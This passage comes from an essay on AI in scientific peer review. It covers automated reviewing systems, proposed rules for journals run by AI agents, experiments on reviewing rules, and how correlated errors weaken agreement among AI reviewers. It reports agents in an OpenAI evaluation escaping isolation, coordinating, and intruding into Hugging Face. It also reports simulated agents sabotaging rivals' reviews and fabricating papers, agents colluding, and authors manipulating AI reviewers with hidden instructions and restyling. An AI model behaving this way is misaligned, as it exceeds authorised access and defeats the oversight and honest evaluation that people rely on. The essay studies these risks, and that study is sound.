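The best-known argument about obsolescence in AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton describes how researchers in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that used more computing power eventually overtook those systems. The lesson may also apply to the reviewing systems that conferences have built, although the essay isn't about peer review.

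The ICLR system, for instance, used a chain of five language models because its designers found that a single model was not enough to write good feedback and format it correctly. One of the five only did the formatting, and an automatic test then checked the result. This was sensible with Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, but a conference using a current model would probably need fewer of these steps. At AAAI, separate software converted each PDF into text, and a few papers with unusual graphics had to be converted manually. Better models may make this conversion unnecessary as well.

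Even so, a tool can be worth building if it will be obsolete in three years. AAAI's staged system caught 21 percentage points more of the planted flaws than the single prompt did, and it was cheap to run. AAAI had to review its 2025 submissions with the models available then. Some of the work will also stay useful after those models are replaced. Researchers can use random assignment to test any future feedback system, and they can use AAAI's procedure for planting flaws to make a new test from other papers.

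Rules can become obsolete too, and a compulsory rule may be harder to discard than software. In *Peer Review 2027*, which is about language models in social science, Munger doubts that any single set of policies will keep working as the technology and its use change. Munger still thinks journals should start collecting data on submissions and publication rates now, and surveying authors, reviewers and editors, so that they can adapt the policies later.

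### What untested automation could damage

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They object to automating judgments that affect acceptance before anyone has studied the consequences, though they don't want to ban every use of AI by reviewers. They compare such automation with earlier automated decision systems that turned out to be discriminatory only after organisations had adopted them.

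They think any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of opinion that several experts provide, and its scores must be hard for authors to raise without improving the science. Their experiments suggest that current systems fail both conditions, since AI reviewers resembled each other more than human reviewers do and gave higher scores to papers that a language model had merely rewritten.

Baumann and colleagues then set out what they want from a venue before it uses AI in reviewing at scale:

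- The venue should try to manipulate the system itself, both with hidden instructions and with automatic rewrites of papers. A system that is trivially easy to manipulate should not influence acceptance.
- It should show that the system is accurate enough, which includes not reporting too many errors that aren't there. Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates as high as 35 percent for current error-detection tools. That may be tolerable for authors checking their own drafts, but they consider it too high for a tool that influences reviewers.
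- It should publish the system's prompts, the model versions and the details of how the system fits into the review process, so that outsiders can audit it.

They also ask for studies of how AI suggestions affect reviewers' behavior, because people who start from an AI's suggestion may stop forming their own opinions. If so, keeping a human in charge won't preserve the variety of opinion.

The paper considers the objection that better AI will resolve these concerns. It argues that even a reviewer that met both conditions would leave open who is accountable for mistakes and whether a scientific community should let AI systems shape the direction of its research. It also argues that the prospect of better systems does not justify deploying ones that fail today.

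They want to delay the deployment of AI reviewing but continue the research on it, and they praise the ICLR trial and two experiments at 2026 conferences. NeurIPS randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended AI assistance or with structured AI assistance, and area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how each was produced. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to their human reviewers, and asks them how accurate the AI reviews are. The AI reviews don't affect the decision on the paper.

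A system could pass such tests and still do harm. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, worries that venues will build disputed ideas about good science into their software. Hullman distinguishes "integrity filtering", which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, from "epistemic filtering", which tries to judge how good the science is. Running a paper's code to check that it produces the reported numbers is integrity filtering. Ranking papers by how well their results survive changes to the data or the analysis is epistemic filtering, and it is harder to justify, because a machine-learning result might hold up on several datasets either because the method works or because the same kind of data leakage affects all of them.

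Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link machine-detectable signals to research quality, and found that work in this area tends to blur the distinction between the two. Once a signal affects which papers get attention, authors have a reason to work on the signal at the expense of things software can't easily measure, such as better theory. This complicates the model by You and colleagues, in which more checking makes honest work more attractive, because if the checks measure the wrong thing, more checking may only make authors better at passing them.

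Hullman thinks Baumann and colleagues are wrong to aim for a reviewer that authors can't game, because authors will optimise for any signal that affects decisions. Hullman doesn't favour a ban, because venues receive so many papers. Developers should state what each signal is supposed to show, on what assumptions, and how it should affect a decision. AI is already well suited to looking for plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials. The danger of acting too early is therefore much greater for software that ranks papers than for software that catches fake references.

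### Telling good help from bad

Reviewers are already using AI without waiting for their conferences to decide on it. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that an AI detector classified about 21 percent of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. A conference that postpones an official AI reviewer may still get AI reviews, from whatever systems and prompts individual reviewers choose. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) argues that journals should take a deliberate, institutionally governed approach to AI, though it acknowledges that finding the best workflow will take substantial experimentation.

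People who wait for better AI also need a way to recognise it. Suppose that in 2028 a company offers a conference an AI reviewer and says it outperforms people. The conference could compare its scores with those of human reviewers, but human reviewers miss errors too. It could ask another AI system to grade the reviews, but it would then need to know whether to trust the grader. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) presents a benchmark built from 100 planted errors. It describes AI review as increasingly good but argues that relying on it requires knowing what it catches. Someone has to build such tests before the conference can choose well, and keep the answers out of the models' training data.

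Journals can collect some useful evidence without knowing which papers are good. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, suggests giving an AI assessment to randomly chosen reviewers and comparing how much reviewers disagree with and without it. This would show whether the assessment changes reviewers' behaviour, although reviewers who agree more may be making the same mistake.

Conference organizers who want to know in 2028 whether AI has improved their reviewing will also need records of how well people reviewed without AI. Such records are becoming harder to collect at ICLR, where more than half of the reviews already show signs of AI use.

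## The case for provisional rules tested by experiment

Some of the evidence people want before committing to a rule exists only after somebody has tried it. For example, it is hard to know whether agents that must review papers in order to publish will review them carefully until a venue tries the requirement. Törnberg, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, would therefore introduce rules for agents now but treat each as a hypothesis, compare it with an alternative and revise it if it does badly.

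Törnberg opens with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation worked. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) starts from the premise that a large population of agents will acquire some organisation whether or not anyone designs it. One incident can't establish that premise in general, and these agents weren't publishing papers, but it suggests that agents without designed rules may make their own.

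Törnberg cites a much older argument for testing rules. In "Reforms as Experiments" (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that governments should introduce reforms in ways that show whether they work. One of his examples was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths fell by about 12 percent the next year, but the governor had acted after an exceptionally bad year, so deaths might well have fallen anyway. Campbell looked at earlier years and nearby states to get a better estimate of the crackdown's effect. Similarly, if a conference changes its rules after an unusually bad round of reviewing, the next round may be better even if the new rules had no effect.

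Törnberg also draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. Ostrom distinguished between everyday rules, rules for changing them, and rules about who has authority to decide. At a journal, these might cover how many reviews an author owes, how that number can be changed, and who sits on the committee that votes on it. A journal that wants revisable rules has to settle all three in advance.

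### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science done by agents:

- Those who use a shared resource, such as reviewers' time, contribute to it.
- Editors and reviewers gain authority by performing well, give reasons for their decisions, and face independent appeals.
- Institutions separate tasks that need different standards, such as judging whether a result is sound and whether it matters.
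- Reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, different model families, and record their opinions before seeing anyone else's.
- Publication is provisional, and people or agents who replicate or successfully challenge a result get credit for it.
- Humans set the goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose their methods.
- The institution monitors the effects of its rules and revises them.

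The contribution principle leads to a system that Törnberg calls "evaluate-to-publish". Operators earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews or make editorial decisions, and they spend credits to submit papers. A paper that needs more evaluation requires more credits.

Suppose a paper needs four reviews, and submitting it takes four credits, earned at one per review. Agents would then supply as many reviews as their papers need. In the model by You and colleagues, capacity B would grow in step with the number of claims R, so verification pressure Λ would stay at 1 however many papers the agents wrote. But this works only if the reviews are real checks. If three quarters of them are superficial, actual capacity is a quarter of the credited capacity, and Λ is 4.

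Törnberg expects some operators to farm credits or collude, and suggests having reviews themselves reviewed, which also takes up some reviewing capacity. Newcomers must either review before they can publish or receive some credits to start with, and free credits would tempt operators to register under many names. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations accountable, rather than the agents themselves.

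Under the separation principle, Törnberg would publish any finding that meets the standard of evidence, including the replications and negative results that journals tend to reject. Törnberg would use judgments of importance only to rank papers and guide further research.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives some idea of how this might turn out. It describes how 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, reviewing each other's work and founding a journal. The reviewing agents checked the code and reran experiments, according to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). In a blind comparison of 202 agent papers with human preprints, two AI judges scored the agents higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00) and the humans higher for novelty (7.45, against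 7.05).

AI judges may score the work of other AI systems too generously. But if the scores are roughly right, a journal that tested only for soundness would accept most of what such agents write, and readers would depend on the ranking to find anything worth reading. In this project, people had to go through the papers afterwards to decide which results deserved attention.

### A trial of compulsory reviewing

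Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, such as compulsory or voluntary reviewing. Törnberg doesn't spell out a protocol, but one could work as follows, with invented numbers.

Researchers set up 20 populations of 100 agents each. In ten of them, an operator must earn four review credits before submitting a paper. In the other ten, agents may review as much or as little as they like. Every population has the same computing budget, so reviewing takes time away from research, as it would in practice.

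The researchers then plant 200 papers with known errors in each population, along with some sound papers to measure false alarms. Suppose that under voluntary reviewing, 40 percent of the flawed papers get a review and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in those papers, or 24 percent of all the planted errors. Under compulsory reviewing, every paper gets reviewed, so reviewers have to catch more than 24 percent of the errors to do better. If they are hurried and catch only 20 percent, the rule has produced far more reviews but slightly worse checking.

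Planted errors show only whether reviewers find the kinds of faults that the researchers thought to plant. Törnberg would also give the agents research tasks whose answers outsiders can verify, and have outside teams try to replicate some findings. These measures show whether the published record is more reliable, which is the rule's purpose. Törnberg would separately measure whether agents keep to their authorised goals and resist unauthorised coordination, because a rule could improve the science while making the agents harder to control.

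Agents in one population influence each other, so 200 errors planted there are not 200 independent tests. If the share of errors caught typically varies by 5 percentage points between populations under the same rule, ten populations per rule give a margin of error of about 4.4 points on the difference between two rules, which is too wide to tell a catch rate of 24 percent from one of 20 percent. With forty populations per rule, the margin falls to about 2.2 points.

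The researchers should decide before the trial what would count against compulsory reviewing. They might reject it if reviewers catch no more planted errors for the same computing budget, if fewer findings survive replication, or if operators start trading favourable reviews. Without criteria set in advance, they could keep changing the agents' instructions until the results favour the rule they prefer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that such experiments are open to the practices that inflated false positives in research on people, including switching outcomes and reporting selectively.

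### What exists so far

Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit experimental journal for research agents, which use it through an API. A "constitution" sets out the rules in machine-readable form, and its version numbers let outsiders see when a rule changed. A public log records activities and decisions. Operators have persistent identities and are accountable for what their agents do, and the journal records which model produced each contribution.

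MoltJournal puts the first five of the seven principles into practice, but Törnberg reports no results from it, and none seem to be public. To test whether its rules are better than others, the journal would have to assign submissions randomly to different rules, or somebody would have to run a comparable journal with different ones. Törnberg declares the journal as a competing interest, which is a good reason for other people to evaluate it.

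*Research City*, the system that Asaria and colleagues built, is further along. Its agents compete for computing time by submitting proposals, and a panel of three AI judges scores them. Labs have filed about 150 proposals, and a few dozen have become projects. On a 100-point scale, the judge of boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower than the judges of method and value did. Either bold proposals are scarce or the judge is too harsh, and the team can find out which by changing the judge's instructions and rescoring the same proposals. A funding agency can't do this with the same human reviewers, because they would remember the proposals.

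Asaria and colleagues describe their settings as uncalibrated and haven't yet compared the system with other ways of organising agents on the same computing budget, but they cite two smaller comparisons. In simulated markets, enforced rules reduced severe collusion between AI agents from 50 to 5.6 percent of runs, while instructing the agents not to collude gave no reliable improvement. In a research setting, 16 agents organised with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with the same budget.

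*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of reviewing rules. It simulated conferences in which reviewers compete with the authors they review, and gave matched populations different submission limits. Under one rule, every agent could submit three papers per round. Under another, agents with higher past scores could submit more, so a reviewer who gave a rival an unfairly low score could also reduce the rival's future submissions.

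When the agents calculated what would get them the most acceptances, they took 10 percent of their chances to sabotage a rival under the equal limit and 61 percent under the score-based limit. Sabotage reduced the total value of the accepted papers by 1.5 percent under the equal limit and 13.5 percent under the score-based limit. A conference could learn from this, before trying such a rule on anyone, that tying submission rights to past scores is risky.

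### Whether the results will last

Li and colleagues also replaced the calculating agents with language models, and the results changed. In worlds without alliances, switching from the equal limit to the score-based one had opposite effects on sabotage by two models available in the same year. Agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from taking 12 percent of their opportunities for sabotage to taking 20 percent, while those running on Qwen3.7-Flash went from 14 percent to 10 percent.

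The DeepSeek agents also fabricated fewer than 1 percent of their papers, while the Qwen agents fabricated more than half. Someone who tested a rule against fabrication only on DeepSeek would probably have concluded that the rule was unnecessary. Some of Qwen's choices may reflect confusion, since in about half of their decisions Qwen's author agents asked for more than their budget or submission limit allowed.

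Even the effect of sabotage on the conference depended on the agents. Under the score-based limit, sabotage raised the total value of accepted papers by about 15 percent among the DeepSeek agents, perhaps because they held back fewer papers when it was possible. Newer models could differ again. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free riders in games where players contribute to a common pool. A reviewing duty is meant to prevent such free riding.

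Supporters of provisional rules can reply that this is why they want repeated trials. A rule that works across several model families is a safer choice than one that works for a single family, and researchers can rerun the trial when new models appear. But the cheap trials leave out most of the research. Li and colleagues needed about 141,000 calls to language models to simulate 90 conferences, in which agents chose between options with stated costs and chances of acceptance but never wrote or read a paper. Trials with agents that did real research would be more informative but much more expensive.

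The size of a trial matters as well. If each paper has R reviewers drawn at random from the A − 1 other agents, and its author has m allies among them, the expected number of allies reviewing it is

E = R·m/(A − 1).

If each paper has four randomly assigned reviewers and its author has four allies, the expected number of allies reviewing the paper is about 0.33 in a trial of 50 agents and 0.003 at a venue with 5,000. A small trial could therefore make collusion look much worse than it would be at a large conference. But if reviewers can bid on papers, a large venue may offer little protection. In a simulation with 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.24 percent of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment, and 71 percent when the venue granted 30 percent of allies' bids. To be of much use, a trial has to assign reviewers the way the venue does.

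Career incentives are harder to reproduce in a simulation. Experimenters can tell agents to maximise acceptances, but that doesn't capture the incentives of an operator who needs tenure or has a promotion deadline, or of a paper mill that sells authorship. Simulations also lack anything like the list of approved journals that seems to have encouraged AI writing at some business schools. Researchers could at least add a second journal with looser rules and see how many agents switch to it. To learn how people respond, they would need a pilot at a real venue, and even that might end before hiring committees changed what they reward.

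Pilots can also be mistaken for endorsements. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Ali Knott, a professor of AI in New Zealand, said it was acceptable for a conference to experiment with AI authors and reviewers, but far too early to advocate giving AI those roles. Knott worried most about how journalists and the public would understand the event.

Provisional rules may also become permanent for more practical reasons. Operators who have saved up review credits have a reason to oppose abolishing them, and the people who introduced the rule may resist too. Campbell contrasted administrators who have staked their reputation on a particular reform with those who promise only to keep trying until the problem improves, and thought the former could hardly risk an honest evaluation. A journal could set an expiry date for each rule and renew it only if the evidence supports doing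 so. But operators who know that a rule will last only a year have less reason to build software that complies with it, or to work out how to cheat, so a short trial may miss the behaviour that a permanent rule would produce.

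## Whether agreement among reviewers is evidence

Törnberg wants a journal's reviewers to be varied, because a second opinion is only useful if it could have differed from the first. Readers have good reason to trust a recommendation shared by five people who have never met, but if the reviewers are five copies of one AI model, the last four add almost nothing. The vote count is the same in both cases, so anyone who relies on it also needs to know how independent the reviewers were.

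### Two venues with AI reviewers

*aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an online archive for papers and research proposals by people and AI systems. An AI reviewer searches the literature and suggests improvements, and the author, usually an AI agent, revises and resubmits the work. Five language models then vote separately, and the work is published if at least three vote to accept it. It counts as "Provisionally Accepted" until enough outside reviewers of different kinds have also evaluated it. The standard for papers is deliberately set just below that of a typical workshop, and the standard for proposals is stricter. The site was public by December 2025, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *aiXiv* (2025).

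Zhang and colleagues tried the process on ten papers by The AI Scientist. The panel accepted one of them at first and seven after revision. For 84 proposals, the number rose from none to 38. The votes on the ten papers were as follows:

| Model | Votes to accept, original papers | Votes to accept, revised papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9 | 10 |
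| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 |
| Panel (three votes needed) | 1 | 7 |

After revision, DeepSeek V3 voted for every paper and Claude Sonnet 4 for none, so a paper passed if two of the other three models voted for it. The totals imply that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, voted together for at least five of the seven accepted papers. Most accepted papers therefore had enough votes for a majority from two models by one developer and a third that accepted everything.

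The rise from one to seven is also hard to interpret, because the agent revised the papers to satisfy an AI reviewer and other AI models then judged the result. In a separate comparison, AI judges preferred the revised papers to the originals 90 to 95 percent of the time, and every time when the resubmission included a letter explaining the changes. No people checked whether the papers had become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple majority of language models may lack objectivity, and they allow for additional human and AI reviewers.

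Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, gave people more of a role. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report that they rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

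The three models' average scores differed widely, from 2.30 for GPT-5 to 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. In one review, Gemini called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or the results cherry-picked. A paper that got 3 from both GPT-5 and Claude could still reach the human stage if Gemini gave it a 6. The experts never saw the 174 papers that the AI panel rejected, so nobody knows how many of them were good.

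Even so, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48. A correlation of 1 means two reviewers' scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A reviewer who always gives two points more than another still has a correlation of 1 with them, so a consistent difference in generosity doesn't affect the result. Some of the agreement was well founded. In one case, all three models flagged a contradiction between a paper's abstract and its contents, which anyone can confirm by reading the paper.

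### What five reviewers are worth

Suppose that five reviewers each judge 70 percent of papers correctly, and the majority decides. The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist is almost as accurate as each of them. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10·0.7³·0.3² + 5·0.7⁴·0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If five identical reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right 70 percent of the time, because they are all right or all wrong together. Adding the last four reviewers doesn't improve any decision.

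Unanimous verdicts lose even more of their value as evidence when reviewers share the same errors. Suppose half of all papers deserve acceptance and each reviewer is right 70 percent of the time. If five independent reviewers all vote to accept a paper, the probability that it deserves acceptance is 0.7⁵/(0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or nearly 99 percent. If the five always vote the same way, it is still 70 percent. An editor who mistook these reviewers for independent ones would expect about one mistake in 70 unanimous acceptances and get about 21.

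A similar calculation works for averaged scores. If each score has variance σ², the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. If every pair of scores has correlation c, the variance of the average is σ²·(1 + (n−1)·c)/n. The number of independent scores whose average would vary just as much is therefore

n_eff = n/(1 + (n−1)·c).

Baumann and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.49 between two AI reviewers. At that correlation, five reviewers provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide about as much as two. Tests of an AI system's safety have the same problem when several of them share a flaw.

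The formula is only an illustration here, because it treats all agreement as redundant. If five reviewers gave every paper its correct score, their correlation would be 1 and their effective number would also be 1, even though an editor could trust them completely. Five reviewers who scored papers by rolling dice would have a correlation of zero and an effective number of five, but their scores would be useless. To decide how much weight to give agreement, an editor has to find out how often reviewers are wrong about the same papers.

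### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues' first comparison of AI and human reviewers used all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detector had classified 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and the team compared these with the rest. They converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and measured how similar the vectors were for reviews of different papers. Average similarity was 0.486 among the AI reviews and 0.467 among the others. The AI reviews were significantly more alike in all 21 subject areas, and the gap grew slightly when the team left out summaries and lists of strengths, where reviewers tend to use stock phrases.

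The difference is small and partly due to length. AI reviews were longer on average, and among reviews of similar length the gap was half as large (0.480 against 0.471).

Baumann and colleagues found a bigger difference when they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for more than a fifth of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent. But the two models followed the same instructions and detailed format, which the team acknowledges made their reviews more alike, and reviews with similar wording can still express different opinions.

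The two models' scores for the 60 papers had a correlation of 0.49, while the correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15. But the human reviewers' scores for these papers had a correlation of just 0.14 with each other, or 0.18 across the whole conference. An AI reviewer therefore agreed with a human reviewer about as much as another human did, so the low correlation between AI and human scores doesn't by itself show that AI reviewers ignore what people can see.

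The quality of the papers might account for roughly 0.16 of the 0.49 correlation between the two models. This estimate, 0.15²/0.14, assumes that a human reviewer's scores resemble other people's and the models' only because everyone responds to true quality. The other 0.33 would then come from something that the models share with each other but not with people, which could be a common bias or a real flaw or merit that people overlook. With 60 papers and one pair of models, none of these numbers is precise.

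Baumann and colleagues also asked whether human or AI scores better predict which papers ICLR accepts. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

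Part of this gap is unrelated to review quality. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 0.798 against 0.751. The decision-makers had also read the reviews and may have discounted those that looked machine-written. Human scores predicted the decisions better, but the decisions may have been wrong. Human and AI scores together predicted the decisions best, with an AUC of 0.884 on the 8,015 papers, as one would expect if the decision-makers considered both.

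In one experiment, restyling papers without new research raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were in tone and emphasis, although a few of the new versions contained invented results. All three models raised their scores more often than they lowered them. An author who finds a style that raises one model's score may therefore raise the scores of the other models on a panel too, whereas human reviewers have more varied tastes. No human reviewers scored the restyled papers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have resisted the restyling.

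A single AI review can still be very good. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington, who run a service at Harvard that pays people to review draft papers. They had Claude Opus review the same papers and asked three former journal editors to compare ten pairs of reviews. The editors preferred the AI review 87 percent of the time, which would be 26 of 30 judgments if each editor judged every pair. GPT-5.5 judged all the pairs and preferred the AI review every time. King had expected to find a justification for human reviewing. But a journal that replaced three human reviews with three AI reviews could get reviews that are individually better and less varied. King and Worthington warn that AI may make science more homogeneous.

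### When the right answers are known

Most papers have no agreed list of errors, so nobody can check whether their reviewers make the same mistakes. Researchers have studied shared errors on simpler tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli applied the effective-number formula to the models' errors, so that shared correct answers wouldn't count as redundancy, and found that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

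The majority answer of the nine models was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Agreement was still informative, because unanimous answers were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent overall. But it was much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, who should almost never all give the same wrong answer.

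Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that errors were more correlated among the more accurate models they tested than among the less accurate ones. They asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better, using a benchmark with reference answers. Five small open models had an average accuracy of 66 percent, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

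Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause of the shared errors. Mistakes in the benchmark may contribute, because if a reference answer is wrong, three excellent judges will all appear to make the same mistake. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, since leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among more accurate models, but it found that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers. It is therefore sensible to require different developers on a panel, but this doesn't guarantee that the models' errors will be independent.

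Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, where the leading models did worse, the mixed panel was more accurate. An editor therefore can't tell from effective numbers which panel makes the best decisions.

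A majority can also outvote the one reviewer who is right, although a dissent is useful only if someone can tell whether it is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but if the questions had four options, 15 random guessers would include a correct answer about 99 percent of the time.

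### A shared record of checks

People who read a paper often check part of it. One researcher works through a proof, another runs the code, and a reading group notices an unfair comparison. Most of what they find stays in private notes, so the next reader starts again. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a shared record, alongside journals and conferences, where researchers attach each check to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper. Others could cite these entries, so researchers would get some credit for checking.

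Contributors would record their own assessment before they could see anyone else's. They could revise it later, and the system would keep both versions. Zong and Zhang cite experiments outside peer review in which seeing other people's opinions made judgments less diverse without making them more accurate. Recording assessments first prevents reviewers from copying each other but doesn't address shared training, so each entry would also state how independent the contributor is and whether and how they used AI.

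Entries would also state how deep the check went, on a ladder of eight levels:

| Level | What the contributor did |
|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | Said what the paper is about and who might need it |
| 1. Comprehension | Set out its claims, assumptions and limits |
| 2. Claim check | Checked one step, citation, figure or assumption |
| 3. Technical audit | Examined a substantial part of the proof, method or statistics |
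| 4. Artifact execution | Ran the authors' code or inspected their data |
| 5. Reproduction | Recreated the results with largely the same data and procedure |
| 6. Independent replication | Tested the finding with new evidence |
| 7. Downstream validation | Used or extended the result successfully |

The ladder is meant to keep ten casual endorsements from outweighing one detailed audit, but a higher level isn't always stronger evidence. If test data has leaked into a model's training data, running the authors' code (level 4) will reproduce the inflated result every time, while an audit (level 3) could find the leak.

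Zong and Zhang also want to direct people to the checks that would be most useful. They suggest ranking each combination of claim, contributor and level by

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) / expected cost.

Fit is how well the contributor can do the task. Uncertainty is how unsettled the claim is, value is how much depends on whether it is true, and neglectedness is higher for claims that few people have checked. Independence is lower for contributors who share a lab, model, code or professional network. Marginal gain is how much a check at that level would add to what people already know. Expected cost includes time, access and computing.

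Suppose two mathematicians could check the same lemma equally well, but one works in the authors' lab and has an independence of 0.3, while the other is an outsider with an independence of 0.9. The outsider gets three times the priority, so the colleague would have to charge a third of the cost to rank equally.

Nobody has yet estimated these terms for real papers. Because the formula multiplies and divides seven quantities, an error of a factor of two in each could make a score 128 times too high or too low. Zong and Zhang call the formula illustrative and want pilots to test whether the checks it ranks highly are worth doing. The rest of the proposal is also untested. They accept that different sciences need different standards, and that authors could flood an open record with plausible but worthless work. In response, they would admit papers to the record without promising expert attention,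 and display a notice when no qualified person has evaluated a paper.

### What can be built now

Conferences can now start recording each reviewer's first judgment separately, along with the model and version behind any AI review. They will need both, not just a final verdict or an average score, to work out which reviewers tend to be wrong about the same papers, whether those reviewers are people, today's models or much better ones.

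It is just as useful to record what each reviewer did, such as running the code, because that information will still be meaningful when today's reviewing models are obsolete. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026) reports that in the trial with 936 research agents, the organisers followed up important criticisms by running code and looking at the data, which reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. It is unclear whether the papers or their critics had been wrong, and the trial's own report has not been peer reviewed. But running the code seems to have settled questions that the agents' opinions had not. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI reviewers, whose checks come from inside the same system as the research, from laboratory tests and programs that verify proofs, which are independent of that system.

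Papers with known faults, like the ones AAAI used to test its system, can also show how often reviewers miss the same fault. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose a voting method before applying it to new cases.

The voting rule should stay adjustable. Three votes out of five was a reasonable first guess for aiXiv, but nobody can say how much evidence those votes provide without knowing how the five models' errors overlap, and the overlap will change whenever a model changes. A conference could treat the number of reviewers, the votes needed and the weight of each vote as settings in its rules, and recalculate them from its trusted papers each time it changes reviewers.

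## Whether adversarial review finds the errors that matter

When a panel votes, an objection counts as one vote against a paper, even if it proves that the main result is wrong. Adversarial review gives such an objection more weight. A critic who shows that test data leaked into the training data should be able to stop a paper that four other reviewers liked.

A full version of adversarial review has five parts: an independent critic, access to the research materials, a right of reply, a judge and a public record. Suppose an AI agent claims in a paper that a new training method raises accuracy by two points. The venue assigns a critic with no connection to the agent's operator. The critic gets the paper, the code and the logs of every run, and finds that the agent tried 40 variants and reported the one with the best test score. The operator can reply, perhaps by showing that the same variant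 also did best on separate validation data. A judge who is neither author nor critic then decides whether the objection stands, and the venue publishes the objection, the reply and the ruling.

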